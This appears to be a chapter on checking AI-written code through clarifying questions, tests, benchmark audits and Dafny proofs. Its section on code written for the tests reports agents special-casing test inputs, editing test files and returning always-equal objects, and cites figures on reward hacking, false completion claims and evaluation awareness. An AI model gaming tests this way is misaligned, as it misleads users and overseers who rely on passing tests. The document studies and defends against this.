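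These postconditions are harder to use than the experiment suggests, because a user looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to compare with. In the best combination, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled, but only 39% compiled and also held on the repaired code. Nearly half of those that compiled would therefore have rejected correct code. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones probably do better. Even so, the user should read a failed postcondition before changing the program.

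Endres and colleagues also found that models did better when asked to describe one aspect of a function's behaviour instead of all of it. One function had to replace single spaces with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a dash. GPT-4's full postcondition was wrong, but its simpler one, that the result contains no spaces, was right. The simpler condition misses some faults but is much easier for a user to check.

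### When every program makes the same guess

TiCoder can't generate a question if all of its programs behave the same way. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) show how often this might be a problem. They removed some of the requirements from the descriptions of 49 short programming problems and had two models write five programs per problem. Among programs that passed the one visible test, an average of 54.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's violated a removed requirement. On more than nine problems in ten, either all of a model's passing programs violated a removed requirement or none did.

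Some of the removed requirements were impossible to guess. One request was to swap upper and lower case in a string, and the hidden requirement was to reverse the string if it contained no letters. All five programs left "1234" unchanged, and any sensible programmer would have done the same. The violation rates therefore depend heavily on which requirements the researchers removed, and a single person decided what each problem's full requirements were. But some users do have unusual requirements, and they need to state them, because comparing ordinary programs will never reveal them.

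*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can detect some shared guesses by starting from questions. It has a model list many possible questions about a request and give two plausible answers to each. The model writes three programs for each answer, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps a question if, on at least one input, two or more of the three programs for each answer agree with each other, but the two answers lead to different results. This way, the model also writes programs for the answer it wouldn't have chosen. CONTRA still depends on the model thinking of the question, and it's hard to imagine one asking whether to reverse "1234".

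### Whether assistants ask when they should

Early models usually wrote code when they should have asked a question. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) made 762 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete versions of 164 short Python problems, and the models still responded with code more than 60% of the time. Some of those responses were reasonable. For example, one altered problem said to increase each element of a list "by a number", but its examples still showed every element going up by 1, so the number could be inferred. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) found that some of the altered descriptions had changed too little to call for a question, and rewrote them.

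*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in real codebases using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each issue to remove details, and another copy of GPT-4o played the user, answering the agents' questions using the full issue. When the agents had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues.

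When asking was optional, whether agents did so depended on the model and the instructions. When merely allowed to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened issues. When told that asking was critical to success, it asked none on 18% of them, and it asked unnecessarily on 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked unless required to. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about four questions per issue, while Qwen, when it had to ask, asked about six, including some that the code could have answered.

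Newer models still vary widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions counted as necessary in a benchmark of incomplete programming problems. CONTRA raised this to 37%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

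Li and colleagues found a much larger benefit. When they told agents to question a simulated client before starting work, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 6% to 49% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5% to 39%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, at 67%. The difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. A model can often guess the missing detail in a short programming problem, but a $4,000 commission contains many details that only the client knows. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success most and trains a model to ask about those.

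The client in Li and colleagues' experiment was a language model that knew the complete requirements, and a second model checked its replies. Real clients have less time and may not know the answers. Agents can also misunderstand a correct answer, so the researchers quizzed them on what the software should do. When an agent answered a question correctly, its code met that requirement 86 to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34 to 68% when it answered incorrectly. A user can give a similar quiz in a few minutes before any coding starts, by asking the agent what the program will do in five specific cases. A wrong answer is a strong sign that the code may not do what the user wants.

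### Listing the decisions after the code exists

Questions asked before the work begins cover decisions that might matter, but once the code exists, the user can ask which decisions the assistant actually made. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical program scrambles the passwords with MD5, which is too weak for the purpose, and keeps its sessions in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts. The request mentions neither choice, and both would pass ordinary tests.

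AssumptionMiner gives a model the request and the code, and asks it to list every decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The user can then change an entry, such as the password method, and the tool rewrites only the affected code. The evaluation compared the models' lists with reference lists that GPT-4o drafted for 180 tasks, with an average of 3.8 decisions each. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for noticing the right kinds of decision, but 0.66 for identifying the decisions themselves. These scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Two developers checked the reference lists for 30 tasks and removed only 2 of 111 entries, which shows that the entries were valid, but the lists may still omit some decisions.

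An agent's account of its decisions is likely to be incomplete. Fang and colleagues made a plugin for Claude Code that combines the agent's report with a review by a second model, which is given the request and the changes but not the report. Across 40 small tasks, the two sources listed 262 decisions, of which 116 appeared only in the review, 89 only in the agent's report, and 57 in both. The small overlap suggests each source misses many decisions, although the plugin matches entries by their wording and may have counted some decisions twice.

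This kind of review is cheap. In one demonstration, the coding cost $0.47, and the report, with a test of one of the decisions, cost another $0.23. Without a plugin, a user can get much of the benefit by opening a new session, supplying the request and the changes, and asking for a list of the decisions made and their alternatives. For a small change that is easy to redo, reviewing the decisions afterward is probably better than answering questions beforehand. For a large job, a wrong assumption found at the end may mean redoing most of the work, so it makes sense to ask the important questions first.

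### How much to settle beforehand

Some tasks are roughly as hard to specify completely as they are to program. The refund rule is one, because it consists almost entirely of exceptions. The specification has to include every exception, and once it does, the code is easy to write. Other tasks are much easier to specify than to program. A program that quickly finds the elements shared by two very long lists may be complicated, but its specification is still one sentence.

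Lahiri replies that users can get most of the value without a complete specification by settling only the points of likely ambiguity, where different models or agents would write programs that behave differently. In the shared-elements example, two answers were enough to choose among four programs. *DevIntent* shows that programs can all behave the same way and still be wrong for a particular user, which is the main weakness of this approach. A sensible division of labour is for users to write down whatever is unusual about their case and let the assistant find the ordinary ambiguities.

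Even then, not every question deserves an answer. Answering is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × time lost to a wrong guess > time to answer

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user two minutes to answer, and the assistant would guess correctly 90% of the time without asking. If a wrong guess would waste an hour, guessing loses six minutes on average, so it's better for the user to answer. If a wrong guess takes only five minutes to correct, the average loss is half a minute, and it's better to let the assistant guess.

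A second objection is that users think of new wishes when they see a prototype, as Easterbrook observed. The Upwork conversations give this some support. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, some perhaps because the client had seen part of the work, though we can't tell from the timing alone.

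### When to build a prototype instead

A quick prototype is better than a written specification when the user can see its mistakes by looking and they are easy to change. Suppose a new screen involves 20 decisions that the user cares about, and the assistant gets each one right 90% of the time. Writing down all 20 at three minutes each takes an hour. Looking at a rough version for ten minutes and then explaining the two decisions that the assistant gets wrong, on average, takes 16 minutes. The rough version may also give the user a better idea than the one they started with.

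Building a prototype to clarify a request works only if the user notices the mistakes. A prototype of a refund page would look fine to someone who tries an ordinary cancellation, and the error might appear only when a customer returns half of a discounted order. For rules with rare cases, going through examples like that one with the person responsible for the rule works better. Written requirements are also safer when several people have to agree, or when an early version would already touch real money or stored data.

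Many jobs need both methods: the user can try out the screen as a prototype and settle the refund rule by examples, then keep the approved results as tests for the final version. The prototype's code may be unsafe to use, however. A login page built to try out the layout may store its passwords with MD5, which is insecure. Before putting such code into service, the user should ask for a list of the decisions behind it, including those that never showed on the screen.

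## Checking the result with tests

The user can add approved examples directly to a test suite. The suite takes seconds to run, and every later version of the program has to pass it. A pass shows that the program gave the expected output on those inputs. How much it shows about other inputs depends on how the user picked the tests and where the expected outputs came from.

### What 300 passes show

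If a refund program gets a share p of real requests wrong, the chance that it handles n randomly chosen past requests without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%, and it is even lower for higher failure rates. A user who sees the program pass all 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

For any number of tests, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so

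failure rate < 3 / n, with 95% confidence

The rule of three applies only when a program passes every test in a random sample. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is then below about 3 divided by the number of tests, so 30 passes bound it at about 10% and 3,000 at about 0.1%. If a test fails and an agent changes the program until it passes, the user has to draw a new sample, because the agent has fitted the program to the old one.

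The tests must also be independent and come from real use, so hand-picked tests don't qualify. The raffle organiser could type in 300 lists without a repeated number, see 300 passes, and still have a function that fails on every list with a repeat. People tend to pick the inputs that come to mind first, and whoever wrote the program probably thought of those too. Even real inputs can be too alike. If all 300 refund requests come from one afternoon's sale, they may all involve the same discount and amount to little more than one test.

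Hand-picked tests are still useful because a random sample can miss rare cases. If one request in 500 involves half of a discounted order, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. A user who knows this case is tricky can test it in a second. Hand-picked tests can cover rare cases where a failure would be serious, but the failure rate can't be calculated from them alone, so a random sample is needed to put a bound on it.

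### Who knows the right answer

Testing 300 refunds requires someone to know the correct amount for each one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. If a clerk needs two minutes to work out each refund, the sample takes ten hours. If the clerk also overlooks half of the wrong refunds, the program appears to fail half as often as it does, and 300 passes put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 2% instead of 1%.

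The company could use the amounts it paid in the past, but these may include old mistakes. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a benchmark task with this problem. A project had programmed the operator "is not one of" to do the same as "is one of", and its tests matched this behavior. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, and passes only if the answer is "false". The benchmark copied those tests, so an agent fails if it programs the operator correctly.

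Reference solutions can also be wrong. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, includes one for each problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, rewrote these solutions, compared the old and new versions on many inputs, and found 18 defects in the originals. Ten were logic errors, five were unhandled special cases, and three made the program too slow. A date-checking function, for example, rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made it treat the 31st of any month as invalid. The original tests didn't reveal the error because none of them included a valid date on the 31st.

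### Wrong programs that pass

In that study, Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many wrong programs HumanEval's tests accepted. The benchmark averaged 9.6 tests per problem. They had ChatGPT suggest difficult inputs, then made small random changes to them, such as repeating an item in a list or adding 1 to a number. They used the rewritten solutions to get the right answers. Their method, EvalPlus, produced 764 tests per problem on average. On these tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

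One of the programs that no longer passed was supposed to return the shared elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which removes repeats but doesn't keep the order. The order happened to come out right on the original tests, but not when both lists were [6,8,1].

These models are now old, but later studies found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this benchmark in 2024, after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Each task consists of a reported issue and the project's code from before the fix. The benchmark scores each solution with tests from the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others check that existing features still work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025)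 reports that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined the patches (code changes) that three agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently.

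Differing patches aren't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of them and judged 29% certainly wrong and 5% correct. They couldn't classify the other 66%, often because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. They estimate that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%.

One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. Under one setting, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent turned the check off under that setting, which fixed the reported issue but allowed points with imaginary coordinates. Patches in the sample much more often changed something that the human fix left alone (27%) than left out part of that fix (5%). A user who tests only the requested change would miss these extra changes.

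A larger study found a higher share of wrong patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks and retested 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. A slide presentation of the work, *SWE-ABS* (2026), attributes 46% of the errors to wrong logic and 29% to incomplete fixes, such as repairing the main case but missing related ones.

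At face value, the top agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. The original tests accepted its wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, so they missed about 44% of the agent's failures. For the three-hour task considered earlier, delegation stopped being worthwhile when the check missed more than one failure in six.

But some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. One issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The human fix converts the password to text first. 25 passing patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number, and Yu and colleagues count them all as wrong. The request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so a user who never has one might be satisfied with any of those patches. The true share of wrong patches is probably between Wang and colleagues' 11% and 30%, but nobody can work it out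 exactly without first deciding what the vague issues meant.

### Right programs that fail

The opposite error, a false fail, occurs when a test requires something the user never asked for. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of these tasks, they found flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly.

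In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A program that does everything described in the issue but uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

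The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited. A strong model often failed these tasks, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks had unfair tests, or 16% of the 500. The unaudited tasks may include a few more, though o3 passed them consistently. Brand and Denain had estimated a rate of 5 to 10% in 2025, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that none of the five best agents had solved.

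If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Models could also pass some of the unfair tasks by remembering the answer. The issues and fixes are public, and OpenAI examined models from three companies and found that each could reproduce details of some fixes or descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the Django version that introduced it. A higher score might therefore show only that a model had seen more of the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

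OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Most of the problems were again overly strict tests or missing requirements, but reviewers also found tests that barely checked the request. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task where users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks the requested behavior.

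Someone whose program fails a test has reason to reread the request before asking for a change. If the test checks for something the request doesn't require, changing the program to pass may make it worse.

### Code written for the tests

The wrong patches in these studies may all be honest mistakes. An agent can also pass a test with code that has nothing to do with the request. Suppose the raffle organiser's only test expects [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4]. This function passes it:

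```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]:
        return [1, 3, 4]
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. For any other list with a repeated item, it returns the same wrong result as before.

An agent can write a special case for a test without intending to deceive anyone. The message from a failing test contains all the information needed to write one, and the agent's work usually ends when the tests pass. If the general solution is hard to find, a special case is the shortest way to make the test pass. Training that rewards passing tests can strengthen this habit, because an unnoticed special case earns the same reward as a real solution.

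Such cases are hard to count in ordinary work, because somebody has to read the code to tell a special case from a solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the task description. If a correct function returns 4 for some input, the changed test expects 5, or a second test expecting 5 is added alongside the original. No program can then both follow the description and pass, so every pass means that the assistant departed from the description or tampered with the tests. The SWE-bench version excludes changed tasks whose tests can pass with the human fix or with no fix at all.

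The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed the tests on 76% of SWE-bench tasks where one test's expected answer had been changed, and on 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which a user can detect by checking whether the test files have changed. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote special cases like the one above, and some made the function count its calls from the tests and return a different answer each time. Others returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

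Small changes in the setup had large effects:

| Change | Tasks | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and explain when a test is wrong | Short problems with contradictory tests | GPT-5 from 92% to 1% |
| The same | SWE-bench with contradictory tests | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Let the model end the task by asking for human help | SWE-bench with contradictory tests | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, little effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
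| Hide the tests | SWE-bench | Nearly to zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks |

The second row shows that it is risky to rely on instructions alone, since the wording that nearly eliminated the problem on short functions made little difference in large projects. Having a second model read the record of the work is also more reliable on short problems, where Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89% of the improper passes, compared with 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

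These rates show what a model tends to do when it can't find an honest way to pass the tests. In practice, it may fail to find one because a test is wrong, as many of the tests in OpenAI's audit were, or because the task is too hard for the model. The rates don't show how often agents exploit tests in normal use, where most tests agree with the request and an honest pass is possible.

### Newer models

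Newer models exploit tests less, though the figures come from different evaluations and don't form a single trend. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview used an improper solution 37.5% of the time, or 20% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was 24% without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

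Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Such overstepping includes more than exploiting tests, and an agent could also exploit a test without exceeding its permissions, by writing a special case for it.

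The rule of three also applies to a result of zero, so if the evaluation had 100 cases, the true rate in that setting could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test appeared to shape a real choice, and that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. A low rate in an evaluation is therefore good news, but it's still worth checking whether an agent has edited the tests.

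### Tests by the assistant that wrote the code

Many agents write their own tests and report that all of them pass. If the agent wrote the tests by looking at its code, they may record what the code does, including its mistakes. Suppose the refund program counts the 14 days from the order, but the company meant from the delivery. The agent's test might check that a customer who cancels 16 days after ordering gets no refund. The program would pass this test and wrongly refuse a refund to a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive. More tests by the same agent would repeat the misreading.

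A fresh session given only the request can write tests without repeating the code's mistakes. It may still misread the request in the same way, because it has only the same wording to work from. The user has to supply the missing information at some point. A quick way is to ask for the tests as a table of situations and results in plain language, and check only the results. A user can reject the row "ordered on the 1st, delivered on the 8th, cancelled on the 17th, no refund" in a few seconds.

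### Holding some tests back

Withholding some examples from the agent takes almost no effort. The user with forty examples for the date parser could give the agent thirty, chosen at random, and keep ten for testing. If the program passes all thirty but fails four of the ten, the agent has probably fitted the program to the examples it was given. The function with the special case would also fail on any list the organiser had withheld.

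Hiding only ten examples avoids much of the drop in performance that Zhong and colleagues found when they hid every test, because the agent can still learn from the other thirty. The user should make those thirty read-only, or restore the original files before the final run. A program that passes all ten hidden examples could still have a failure rate as high as roughly 30%, so these examples can expose a badly fitted program but can't establish that it is reliable. Once the agent has seen why its program failed a hidden test, the user needs a new test to replace it.

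### Testing a property on random inputs

A property-based test checks a postcondition on hundreds of inputs that the computer generates. This takes a few minutes to write and avoids much of the oracle problem, since nobody has to work out the individual answers. For the raffle organiser, the rule is that a number appears once in the result if it appears exactly once in the input, and otherwise not at all:

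```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    length = random.randint(0, 8)
    numbers = [random.randint(1, 10) for _ in range(length)]
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    for n in set(numbers + result):
        expected = 1 if numbers.count(n) == 1 else 0
        assert result.count(n) == expected
```

The usual duplicates code fails this test almost immediately, and so does the version with the special case. The range from 1 to 10 makes repeats common. With numbers from 1 to a million, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the thousand lists contained a repeat, so the wrong code would almost certainly pass. For the same reason, you can't use a thousand passes on random lists to set an upper limit on how often the code fails on real raffles, unless real lists look like the random ones.

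For some programs, any rule that fully defines the correct output is as complicated as the program itself, but partial rules can still catch errors. For example, a refund should never be negative or exceed what the customer paid. A program that refunds nothing to anyone satisfies both rules, so the user also needs some examples with known correct refunds. For the date parser, a test can write a random date in one of the permitted formats and check that the parser returns the same date.

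### Planting errors to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches errors. A tool or a language model makes a small deliberate error in a copy of the program and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they wouldn't catch that error in the real program either, and the user knows which test to add.

Suppose the refund rule allows cancellation up to 14 days after delivery. One test checks that a customer who cancels on day 3 gets a refund, and another checks that a customer who cancels on day 40 doesn't. In both tests, the parcel arrives on the day of the order. The table shows which of four planted errors the tests detect as the user adds more tests.

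| Planted error | Days 3 and 40 | Days 14 and 15 added | Late delivery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after 14 days instead of before | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Day 14 itself doesn't count | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |
| The limit is 15 days | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Days run from the order | Missed | Missed | Noticed |

In the last test, a customer places an order on the 1st, receives it on the 6th and cancels on the 16th, which is 10 days after delivery but 15 days after the order. The five tests now cover cases that the first two missed, and a hundred more tests between day 3 and day 10 would have added nothing.

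Planted errors are more useful for choosing tests when they resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues tried to cut their 764 tests per problem to a handful that would still reject wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 86%, close to its original 88.4%, on about 11 tests chosen so that every branch of the code ran. It scored 82.9% on the same number chosen to detect mechanical errors, such as "<" in place of "≤". On about 14 chosen to detect mistakes that other language models had actually made, it scored 78.7%, close to the 76.2% with the full set. Running every line is therefore a weak standard for a test suite, even though many tools report it. Yu and colleagues similarly have a model write plausible but wrong fixes and then add tests to reject them.

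A surviving error does not always mean that a test is missing. Changing "at most 14 days" to "fewer than 15 days" makes no difference if the program counts whole days, so no test can detect the change. Someone has to recognise such cases, and a large program may have many.

### Comparing two versions

The check that takes the most work requires a second program for the same request. As with TiCoder, the user has to judge only the inputs for which the two programs give different outputs.

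Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of at least €80. A customer buys items for €60 and €40, pays €90, and returns the cheaper one. The first version of the program refunds €36, the discounted price of the item. The second refunds €30, because the €60 item alone wouldn't have earned a discount. Both amounts are defensible, and neither programmer necessarily made a mistake. The disagreement shows that the refund rule doesn't settle this case, and the rule's owner can then decide it in a minute.

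Wang and colleagues' method compares a patch with the human fix, looking only for inputs that make the two behave differently. On 133 patches where they could also try other tools, it found a difference in 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. This is partly because the generators often couldn't run on the projects at all, and partly because they are designed to cover as much code as possible rather than to find differences between two versions.

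The comparison takes much less work when a working program already exists. After a library upgrade, the user can run the old and new versions on a copy of last week's real inputs. Every unexpected difference needs an explanation. If those inputs are a fair sample and all 3,000 outputs match, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of new differences, with about 95% confidence. The comparison won't reveal faults that both versions share.

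Two versions by language models can share faults too, even when neither model has seen the other's code. If each independently misread one decision in ten, both would be wrong on only 1% of decisions. But Haing and colleagues found that programs by a single model tend to share their misreadings. Using models from different companies may help with slips in the code, but if the request doesn't give a start date, both will probably count the 14 days from the same one.

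## Checking the result with a proof

A program that gives the right output on 3,000 inputs can still fail on the next one. A machine-checked proof rules out such failures for every permitted input, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that it does so only relative to a particular specification and its assumptions. A computer can check the steps of a proof from a coding assistant, but the user still has to check what the proof shows and what it assumes.

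Three languages appear in most of the research on AI and proofs:

- Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which looks for proofs automatically.
- Verus adds the same kind of automatic verification to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software.
- Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

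Rocq, an older proof assistant once called Coq, works much like Lean.

### A small verified function

Suppose an order arrives in several parcels, and the owner of the refund rule has decided that the 14 days start with the last one. The program then needs the largest number in a list of delivery days. In Dafny, this could be:

```dafny
method LastDelivery(days: seq<int>) returns (last: int)
  requires |days| > 0
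  ensures last in days
  ensures forall d :: d in days ==> d <= last
{
  last := days[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |days|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |days|
    invariant last in days
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> days[j] <= last
  {
    if days[i] > last { last := days[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which limits the inputs to lists with at least one day. The two "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which requires that the result is one of the days in the list and that no day in the list is later. Without the first "ensures" line, a function that returned the latest day plus one would pass, and every customer would get an extra day. A function that returned the first day in the list would also pass if the second line were missing.

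The "invariant" lines are statements that must be true before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny checks three things about them:

1. They are true at the start. The function has looked at one day, and that day is the latest so far.
2. If they are true before a pass, they are true after it. Either the new day is later and replaces the old result, or it isn't and the old result stands.
3. When the loop ends, they imply the postcondition. By then i equals the length of the list, so the last invariant covers every day.

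This is a proof by induction, so it works for a list of any length. Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make the step fail. If the solver proves there are none, the step holds. If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">" in the comparison, the second step would fail, and Dafny would report the invariant it couldn't prove.

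Writing invariants used to take a large part of the effort. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes them as a barrier because most developers have never studied the logic behind them. A language model can now suggest them, and the user doesn't have to trust the suggestions, since Dafny accepts only invariants that it can prove. The user still has to read the "requires" and "ensures" lines, because the proof would succeed even if the company had meant the 14 days to start with the first parcel.

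### Programs that are proved and useless

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program can meet it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

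Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists and that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". One clause ruled out repeats in the result. The other, slightly simplified, was:

```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in result ==> (n in a && n in b)
```

With `==>`, every number in the result must be in both lists, but the result can leave out numbers that the lists share. The empty list therefore passes again. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` also requires every shared number to appear in the result.

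A verifier doesn't detect this kind of mistake. Amster and colleagues used a collection of 182 textbook examples that all pass verification by design, even though their Dafny specifications don't match their English descriptions. In one, the description is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification is to remove the last.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification can be unsound, meaning that it rejects correct behaviour, or incomplete, meaning that it accepts incorrect behaviour. These are Lahiri's terms, and some researchers use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. An unsound specification causes false fails, which waste time but attract attention. An incomplete one causes false passes, which the user may never discover.

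The user can test both properties before anyone has written the program. They first take an input with a known correct output and check that the specification accepts the pair. They then mutate the output, or change it slightly, and check that the specification rejects the new pair. The table shows this test for the common elements of [1,2,3] and [2,3,4].

| Output | One-way specification | Two-way specification |
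|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the correct answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3,2] | Accepts | Accepts |

Both specifications are sound on this example, but the one-way version rejects only two of the five mutated outputs, while the two-way version rejects four. Lahiri measures completeness as the share of mutations that a specification rejects, to allow for tasks with several right answers. A score below 100% doesn't prove that a specification is incomplete, because whether [3,2] is a mistake depends on whether the user cares about order. The mutations should resemble mistakes that people and models make.

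Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) applied this method to about 150 Dafny specifications that people had already rated. The results mostly agreed with the ratings, but they exposed three wrong ratings and two specifications with copying errors.

Preconditions also need checking. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty precondition requires each item to be strictly larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeats. A program could be proved correct under this precondition and still return the wrong position in [10,20,20,30], because the proof doesn't cover that list. If no input can meet the precondition, every program can be proved correct.

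Users who can't read Dafny can ask for the specification to be translated back into English. Amster and colleagues had one model describe a specification without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the description with the request. On the Dafny examples, this method was right 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, compared with 89% when a single model compared the request and specification directly with the same hints. The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge they tried. But a person can also be the judge, since anyone who asked for a function to remove the first element will notice a description that ends "all elements except the last one".

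### Proving a given specification

Writing verified code involves writing a specification, writing a program and proving that the two agree. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the largest early benchmark, tested only the last two steps. Nine models were given nearly 7,000 formal specifications and had to produce a program and a proof for each. The best single model solved 68% of the tasks in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. Counting every task that at least one model solved, the figures were 82%, 44% and 27%. The researchers think Lean results were the lowest mainly because the models' training in Lean had focused on mathematics rather than programs.

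Of the successes sampled for inspection, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. The proofs were valid, but for different tasks from the intended ones.

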